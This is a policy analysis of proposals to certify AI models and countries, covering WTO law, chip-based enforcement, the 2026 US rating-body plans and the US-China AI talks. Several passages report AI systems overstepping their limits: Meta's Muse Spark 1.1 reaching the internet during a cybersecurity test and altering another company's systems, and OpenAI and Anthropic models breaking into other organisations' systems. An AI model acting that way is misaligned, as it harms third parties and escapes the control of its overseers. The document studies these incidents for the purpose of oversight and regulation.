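The Hong Kong ruling, the most relevant to AI, suggests that serious political tension between the United States and China does not by itself justify trade restrictions. A general fear of what future models could do would probably be too weak a justification, but a government might have a stronger case if attackers had already used a rival's model in a major cyberattack.

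A ruling might change little in practice. The United States maintains that each country judges its own security needs. It appealed both of its defeats to the Appellate Body, which has not had enough members to hear cases since December 2019. The appeals therefore left the rulings without legal force, and any country that loses a dispute over AI could try the same tactic.

China has already objected to rules that judge suppliers by country. In May 2026 its representatives told the WTO that a draft European cybersecurity law risked breaking its rules, as Feng (2026) reported in *China Raises Concerns Over EU Cybersecurity Act Revision and Industrial Accelerator Act*. The draft would let the EU designate certain countries as cybersecurity concerns. According to Third World Network, China also criticised the draft's use of "non-technical risks" in 18 sectors. The proposed body would answer part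 of this criticism by judging a country on its AI regulation rather than its politics, but China would still have reason to object if its rivals controlled the grading.

### Tracing AI through a supply chain

Customs officers can inspect a shipment of timber, and certifiers can follow the wood from forest to shop. Trager and colleagues point to such chain-of-custody systems, and to digital marks that record where a file came from. But a foreign model may leave no trace in a product it helped design. If an engineer asks Qwen to improve a brake's design, the finished brake is the same as one a person designed without help.

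Long supply chains make a strict ban unworkable. Suppose a product has ten suppliers, and each has a 10% chance of having used a model from an uncertified country. The chance that at least one did is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, so a complete ban would keep out most such products. If the importing state relied on suppliers' declarations instead, it would mainly catch suppliers who honestly reported using these models.

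A narrower rule would be more practical. It could cover AI systems and products that contain a model, but not goods that a model only helped to design. Sellers would have to name the base model. An inspector with access to the weights could often check the claim, because an adapted model usually remains detectably similar to the original. That would cover many of the renamed Chinese models that worry the American congressional committees, but not models trained on another model's answers.

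The import rule would also have to define where a model comes from. One version would admit AI trained in a certified country, so a Chinese company could rent a data centre in one and train there. A rule based on the location of the developer's headquarters would instead punish a developer that had followed the stricter laws of the country where it trained the model.

### Refusing a certificate to a great power

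Either rival might fail a demanding standard. The United States relies more on voluntary commitments and export orders than on a licensing law for developers. China requires approval for public AI services but hardly tests them for dangerous capabilities. Both would try to write standards that their existing systems met.

FATF's record suggests that large countries are hard to punish. In 2016 it gave the United States its lowest grade for rules on revealing who really owns a company, but did not put it on a list. It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, again without listing it. Listing the Philippines was much easier, because few banks depended on business there.

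Refusing China a certificate would add little pressure, since Washington already restricts its access to advanced chips. Offering one would be a stronger incentive if it helped China get some of those chips. But under the plan a member could still refuse to sell them, so China might change its laws and still get no chips.

If the body refused to certify the United States, it would hurt other members more than the United States. They would have to give up American models and the many products that use them, or break their own rules. The plan therefore seems more likely to extend an agreement between the two rivals to other countries than to force either rival into one.

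### What a certificate reveals about one model

Suppose two countries each develop 20 powerful models a year, and each model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. The certified country's regulator stops 90% of the dangerous models, and the uncertified country's regulator stops half. The chance that at least one dangerous model gets through in a year is about 18% in the certified country and 64% in the uncertified country. The certificate is useful information about the country, but an importer that relied on it alone would let in a dangerous model about once every five years.

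Certifying countries would also hide differences between models from the same country, such as the gap between GLM-5.2 and the DeepSeek models of 2025 in CAISI's hijacking tests. These models would all have been admitted or excluded together, depending on whether China was certified.

A rating of a country's whole system can fail to reflect a single weakness that criminals can exploit, as a money-laundering case shows. In February 2016, thieves stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and moved much of it through casinos in the Philippines. The Philippines was on neither of FATF's lists at the time, but its money-laundering law did not cover casinos. The Philippine Congress extended the law to casinos in 2017.

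Trager and colleagues do not claim that the certificate would replace other checks. Members could set stricter rules or run their own tests, much as the American aviation regulator makes its own assessments alongside ICAO's. An importing state could use the certificate to decide how closely to examine a country's models, and test the most capable models from every country.

### Belfield's variant

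*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed an agency that would look more directly at firms and data centres. It would first check whether companies had followed their published safety policies. Later it could send coded challenges to chips to detect secret training runs without learning what the chips were computing. Finally, it would inspect data centres, perhaps examining only randomly chosen chips to see whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring. Belfield expects this to take many years. The IAEA agreed its model for inspections more than a decade after its founding.

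A separate "Secure Chips Agreement" would impose the penalty. Its members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. This copies the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries without IAEA safeguards. Belfield also describes a joint project by the United States and its allies to develop leading models. That project would get its chips the same way.

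Chips are far easier to trace than a model's influence on a brake. According to Belfield, the most advanced AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 chips, and a register could begin with reports from six companies. Buyers also need new chips every few years, so a country could not escape the agreement for long by stockpiling them.

But Belfield thinks the agency would probably start without China, because of mutual hostility, Chinese objections to the existing chip controls and fears of espionage. It would then certify mainly America's allies. Belfield also acknowledges that the agreement could encourage smuggling and create an unfair divide between countries with and without advanced chips. The scheme depends on the best models continuing to need much more computing power. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American frontier despite the chip controls, which suggests that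 restricting chips is a real but limited penalty. The scheme also would not help an importer judge model weights that are already public.

### A 2026 index without penalties

In November 2026 the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, graded 24 countries, including the United States and China, on their readiness to govern advanced AI. Zeng Yi of Renmin University led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who co-wrote the 2023 plan. The conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses 22 indicators, each graded on a five-step scale from S (highest) to D. It publishes no overall scores or rankings, and a poor grade has no consequences for trade.

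One indicator combines mutual recognition of certificates with the handling of disputes and cross-border enforcement. Fewer than 30% of the countries, so at most seven, reached the top two grades. This figure probably overstates how far countries accept each other's AI tests, because a country can earn an A without recognising any foreign certificate. It can do so if it has taken part in a joint investigation, ruled on a foreign AI provider, and has a procedure for cross-border complaints or for reviewing foreign services. The S grade requires the national accreditation body to belong to an international recognition arrangement, but that arrangement need not cover tests of AI models.

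The other results suggest that few countries could pass a strict certification today. Only five of the 24 countries received one of the top two grades for controlling AI deployment, and only five did so for governing data, supply chains and open models. If the proposed organisation required one of those grades in both areas, it could certify at most five of the 24.

The grades come from public documents, and the researchers recorded a "no" whenever they found no evidence. The grades may therefore understate how prepared a government is if it publishes little, and favor governments that publish many rules. The World Internet Conference recommends that countries compare test methods and run joint evaluations before exploring mutual recognition of the results. That order avoids the 2023 plan's hardest problem because rivals could begin joint tests before agreeing on whom to exclude.

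## Plans of 2026 for a rating body and the talks between the United States and China

Most of the American plans of 2026 would judge models or developers, unlike the 2023 plan to certify whole countries. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded American body that would test the strongest models from every country. The Treasury worked on a similar plan. Neither body seems to have started work by early December, when six American companies were due to hire outside auditors under a voluntary accord with the White House. The United States and China had meanwhile agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents, and American officials expected the two sides to exchange testing methods. Neither country accepts the other's test results, and they do not appear to have begun negotiating over whether to do so.

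### A regulator modelled on the stockbrokers'

Hassabis modelled his plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Brokers who deal with the public must join it and pay its fees, and it can fine or expel them. Its authority comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises it.

The AI version would choose benchmarks and set thresholds on them. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis calls a model that meets these thresholds "Frontier-class" and wants the body to update the thresholds as models improve. At first, developers would volunteer such models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

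A board with a majority of independent technical experts would run the rating body, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biology and deception, and federal agencies and national laboratories would help with the parts that concern national security. The rules would apply to frontier models from any country, open or closed. TechCentral also says start-ups would be exempt, which would leave a large gap, since Moonshot is a start-up. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* describes the exemption as covering models below the frontier, which makes more sense.

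The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI quickly welcomed Hassabis's plan. Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers a federal agency like the aviation regulator, with the power to block a model from its first day, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). A Chinese developer would have reason to distrust either version. Amodei's agency would be part of a rival government, while Hassabis's body would be funded by the developer's American competitors and give their industry seats on the board.

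In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he hoped to have the body working before the end of the year. A few days later, Bloomberg reported in an article republished by Claims Journal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. Companies had complained about how the government had improvised in suspending Fable and Mythos and pressing OpenAI to change a release. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but President Trump had not yet seen it. Officials had not decided who would pay for the regulator, which tests it would run or what the SEC would do.

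Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, accept the FINRA form but think the details will decide whether anyone trusts the body. Two of the three used to work on AI in the government, at the National Security Agency and NIST. The plan's industry funding reminds them of the credit rating agencies before 2008. They also point out that no FINRA examination has ever produced a national security secret, but testing AI models soon would. With early access to every leading model, the body would become one of the world's most attractive targets for spies.

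The plans would let companies pay for shared testing tools but not fund the people who define "safe". Each company would commit to providing both funding and access for several years, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. Results would be divided into a public rating, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. This would suit an American developer, but a Chinese developer would be giving its model to testers who keep their most serious findings in a classified file in Washington. The British inspection of Huawei's equipment made China uncomfortable for a similar reason.

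Nguyen and colleagues expect even the European Union, Britain, South Korea and Japan to hesitate before accepting an American industry-funded body as an international authority. They want to reserve seats for allied governments but do not propose one for China. As TechCentral notes, Hassabis does not explain how the body would compel Chinese developers to submit. The only pressure in his plan is the loss of the American market, which matters little to a developer that gives its weights away.

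### Private auditors and the White House accord

Under the draft Great American AI Act, still a proposal in the summer of 2026, private auditors would test AI models. Just Security says CAISI would run a network of vetted auditors. Just Security also lists the plan among the schemes that could be used for both Chinese and American models, which would have to pass before entering the market. A licence alone would not make an auditor independent. Gujarat's pollution auditors were also officially certified, but they reported honestly only after the factories stopped choosing and paying them.

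The White House Accord on Super Intelligence goes back to that older arrangement. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for all AI.) Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) are carrying out its voluntary commitments, which date from 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the White House said on 3 December that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Such audits also look mainly at how a company manages risk, so a foreign buyer of an OpenAI model would learn something about OpenAI but not necessarily much about the model.

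The US government also has its own review. An executive order of June 2026 directed the national security agencies to work with CAISI on a test of advanced cyber capabilities to determine whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that the test is classified because its thresholds could reveal US cyber capabilities. The order encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release.

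In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) calls this review voluntary in name only, because the government can threaten an uncooperative company with export controls. The review apparently leaves out open-weight models, partly because Nvidia and an association of smaller technology firms campaigned for them.

| Design | Who tests | Who pays | What failure means | Foreign and open-weight models | Status in early December 2026 |
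|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | AI companies | Nothing binding at first, later no deployment in the United States | Both covered | Proposal |
| Treasury plan | A regulator under the SEC | Undecided in July | Undecided in July | Undecided in July | No sign of a working body |
| Great American AI Act | Vetted auditors under CAISI | A choice that affects their independence | Possible loss of market access | Just Security would include both | Proposal when last described, in summer |
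| Review under the June order | National security agencies and CAISI | The government | No formal penalty, but a threat of export controls | Open weights apparently excluded | Being set up since June |
| White House accord | Auditors that the companies hire | The companies | No legal penalty, as the accord is voluntary | The six companies are all American | Auditors due by 31 December |

The two arrangements the government has adopted are therefore the ones that reach Chinese open-weight models least. An American company with a strong closed model may wait a month for a review, while a Chinese company can publish the weights of a similarly capable model without one. MacCarthy gives an American example of the same gap. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet because the testing firm had set up the environment wrongly, and it altered another company's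 systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should excuse it from tests.

### Enforcing a rating through hosts

A rating of a downloadable model has little force if anyone can go on using a model that fails. MacCarthy's answer is to place duties on the companies that distribute and run models. Most users download weights from a repository such as Hugging Face or rent servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law reaches all of these. He does not work out the mechanics, but existing tools suggest how a ban could operate:

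1. The rating body publishes the hash of the weights that failed.
2. Repositories delete matching files and block new uploads.
3. Cloud companies stop offering the model as a ready-made service.
4. Repositories and cloud companies compare suspicious files with the banned weights to find retrained or compressed copies, whose hashes differ.

Rented machines would be harder to police. A cloud company that rents out plain servers does not normally know what its customers run on them, and searching their files would endanger every customer's secrets. It could more easily ask anyone who rents many advanced chips to declare which model the chips are for, though customers could lie.

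A model's size helps the regulator in some cases. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte each. A user would need at least ten Nvidia H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes of memory apiece, just to hold the model, and most companies would rent those chips. A small model that runs on a laptop needs no host after the download, so the duties would barely affect it.

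Timing matters as much as size, because a ban does not remove copies that people already have. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 appeared four days before Moonshot released the weights. A rating body could use a gap like this to reach a verdict before the weights spread. But Moonshot chose that schedule, and another developer could release its weights the day it launches a model.

How well these duties work also depends on who is using the model. Suppose that 950 ordinary companies and 50 attackers want to use a model that has failed, and that 90% of the companies but only 20% of the attackers depend on American hosts. If every host obeys, the ban would stop 855 companies and 10 attackers. It would protect companies well from a model that writes insecure code or follows hidden instructions, but it would do little to protect the public from people who want a dangerous model.

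MacCarthy replies that laws against guns and pirated films also work imperfectly, and that a ban would push failed models into the same underground market as stolen credit cards. That would deter a bank or a software company, but the argument is less convincing for attackers, who already use such markets. He concedes that the duties fail for foreign data centres, foreign developers and their customers abroad, because American law does not reach them. He proposes cooperating with other governments, above all China's.

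Critics also question what the test should measure. They say that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy answers that users can also get around a closed model's safeguards by retraining it or distilling it into another model. But a closed model's provider can watch for retraining and refuse it, so the two cases are less alike than he suggests. Testing open models without their safeguards would answer the critics' objection, but any sufficiently capable one might then fail, including American ones, which the US government wants to succeed.

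### Plans that include China and one that does not

Just before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president for global policy, proposed a network linking CAISI with the AI safety agencies of other countries, including China, according to DigitalToday, a Korean outlet that cited an earlier report by Cryptopolitan. He compared the network to the International Atomic Energy Agency. He also wanted the American government to require testing of the most powerful models before release.

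Like the 2023 plan, such a network would protect secrets by letting each country examine its own developers, but rivals would have to trust each other's officials. OpenAI also stood to gain, because common rules would bind its Chinese competitors.

Just Security's essay on regulating Chinese models goes further and favors a neutral international agency of technical experts whose assessments all governments would accept. It recommends that Washington invite China to help build the agency and write its standards. It does not specify who would employ the experts or what would happen if a government rejected a result. It would be unusual for two rivals to hand such a decision to outsiders, since even in aviation each state keeps the right to refuse an aircraft that another has certified.

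According to MacCarthy, China would have a reason to take part if every model, open or closed, had to pass American tests to enter the American market, because the United States would then have something to offer in exchange for cooperation. He thinks the two countries can work together where their common interest is narrow and technical, as their police forces already do against child pornography networks and online scam centres. Both governments want to stop those criminals, but a model that can break into computer networks may be dangerous to one government and useful to the other.

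A group without China has made more practical progress. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in November 2024 under another name. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Several members' institutes have tested the same model together to learn how differences in method change the results. Mutual recognition would need such tests, because an importer cannot rely on a foreign score without knowing whether its own laboratory would have got a similar one. The network does not certify models. Its members are mostly American allies, so China would have little reason to accept its findings as neutral.

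China has promoted its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and President Xi promoted it at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that November. Asia Society still called it a proposal in mid-2026. By October the plan seemed to have moved forward, since China's commerce ministry was promising benefits to members. The benefits concern exports and joint work, not the testing of models.

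The plans also differ on who should lead. Hassabis wants the United States to start the process, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called in July for an American-led international forum. China wants a global organisation open to all countries, ITPro reported. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither country seems likely to join a body that the other leads, let alone accept its ratings as final.

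### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The United States and China held one round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks lapsed after the change of administration in Washington. They resumed when Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while the United States at first issued no matching statement, as Asia Society points out. Officials also discussed a "no-blame" hotline, on which each side could report an AI incident without admitting fault.

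The first session of the AI talks took place in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also lead the trade talks, chaired it. The arrangement has the advantage that both men can speak for their leaders, but it also ties AI safety to trade, so a dispute over tariffs or farm purchases could interrupt the talks on AI.

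After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and said that the dialogue would cover risks and benefits and continue in November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American version of the announcement, which adds that the leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of AI. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, uses only "AI" in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and does not mention the new name.

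On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. This is the closest the talks have come to the work of a rating body, but sharing test methods would not oblige either side to believe the results.

When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent said in an interview the next day that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA found that no written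 statement from the talks included this agreement. None of these accounts reports an agreement on tests. In the same interview, Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. The US government had tightened its chip controls three days before the meeting.

The dialogue's next session was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Neither government seems to have published any result by early December. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

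The incident channel is the firmest of these agreements, but its main terms are still unclear. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in or a market crash, and he asks who will answer at each end. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that no public statement explains what should follow an alert.

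A government can also report only what it knows. Just Security notes that when models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, the two companies found out days or weeks later. If an American agent got into a Chinese power company's network, China might discover the intrusion first and mistake it for a deliberate attack. Washington could use the channel to deny hostile intent, but Beijing would want evidence, such as the agent's records. To give a quick warning, each country would need its own developers to detect such incidents and report them promptly.

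Even so, the channel could eventually be useful to importers. Evidence from two crashes allowed China to overrule the American certificate for the 737 MAX, and importers could similarly use a record of AI incidents to find out which ratings had been wrong. The two sides would have to name the model involved in each incident and share enough detail for the other to investigate, and they have not said that they will do either.

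### Officials without testers and testers without authority

Mistrust is the obvious obstacle to going further. Asia Society adds a bureaucratic one, which it calls the "expertise-authority gap": the people who know how to test models cannot make decisions for their governments, and the people who can make decisions do not know how to test models. Its account of who does what can be set out like this:

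| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing advanced models | Mainly CAISI, with the Energy Department for nuclear risks | Several research institutes |
| Cyber security and intelligence | The National Security Agency and others | The ministries of state security and public security |
| Deciding on release | No settled owner | The Cyberspace Administration, mainly for content |
| Talking to the other side | The Treasury, with the State Department | The vice premier for trade, with the foreign and commerce ministries |

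CAISI has the most experience evaluating models of any American government body, but it cannot stop a release, and developers work with it voluntarily. It is also subject to political pressure. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations while the government carried out the new executive order. CAISI published its results on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, so the pause either was short or did not cover Chinese models. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that politicians choose which results appear.

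OpenAI's network would have no obvious Chinese member, because China has no agency like CAISI, the obvious American member. The nearest Chinese equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutes that does not test models itself, although some of its members do. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the American trade blacklist, which would make joint work awkward.

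The two sides may also misread each other's requests. Chinese researchers argue that they cannot assess a model properly without access to it, which is true of any tester. Asia Society warns that this can sound like a demand for American technology in Washington. Beijing sees American developers working closely with US security agencies and may treat the developers' models as state assets.

This explanation is persuasive for decisions about release and recognition, which need someone with authority, but it explains less about why the two countries have not tested a model together. CAISI and UK AISI had no power to ban Kimi K3 either, yet they tested it together and published within a week because their governments trust each other. Asia Society itself treats bureaucracy as adding to mistrust, not replacing it.

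It expects one or two years of work to produce a loose set of arrangements, with a channel between technical experts, political supervision and a few narrow measures to build confidence. Misuse of AI for nuclear or biological weapons may be the easiest place to start, since neither government wants others to gain these abilities. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the country's cybersecurity standards committee updated in September 2025, lists these dangers along with loss of control. The two countries therefore already recognize some of the same risks on paper, though China's entry tests hardly measure them. A broader settlement looks remote, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called a "grand bargain" on AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

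### How far this is from mutual recognition

Before the United States and China could accept each other's test results, they would have to take several steps that they have barely begun:

| Step | State of the talks in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Warn each other of incidents | Agreed, but with no public definition of an incident |
| Exchange testing methods | Expected by Bessent, with no published result |
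| Test the same model and compare scores | No joint test announced |
| Agree on which scores are good enough | No common thresholds |
| Check each other's laboratories | No known arrangement |
| Admit a model on the strength of the other's test | No agreement |

American secrecy makes the fourth step especially difficult. The June order keeps the benchmark for dangerous cyber abilities classified, so China could not run the test or know what score its models had to stay below. The United States would have to add an unclassified test for foreign use, which might be less accurate and which developers could train their models to pass.

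Testing the same model would be much easier. Each side could download the same open-weight model, confirm with a hash that the files match, run an agreed set of public tasks and compare the scores. Neither would have to reveal weights or secret questions. If the scores differed, the testers would have to find out why. CAISI and UK AISI left that question open when their joint score for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench differed from CAISI's own. The exercise would give each country some evidence of how the other's laboratories work, without obliging either to admit any models.
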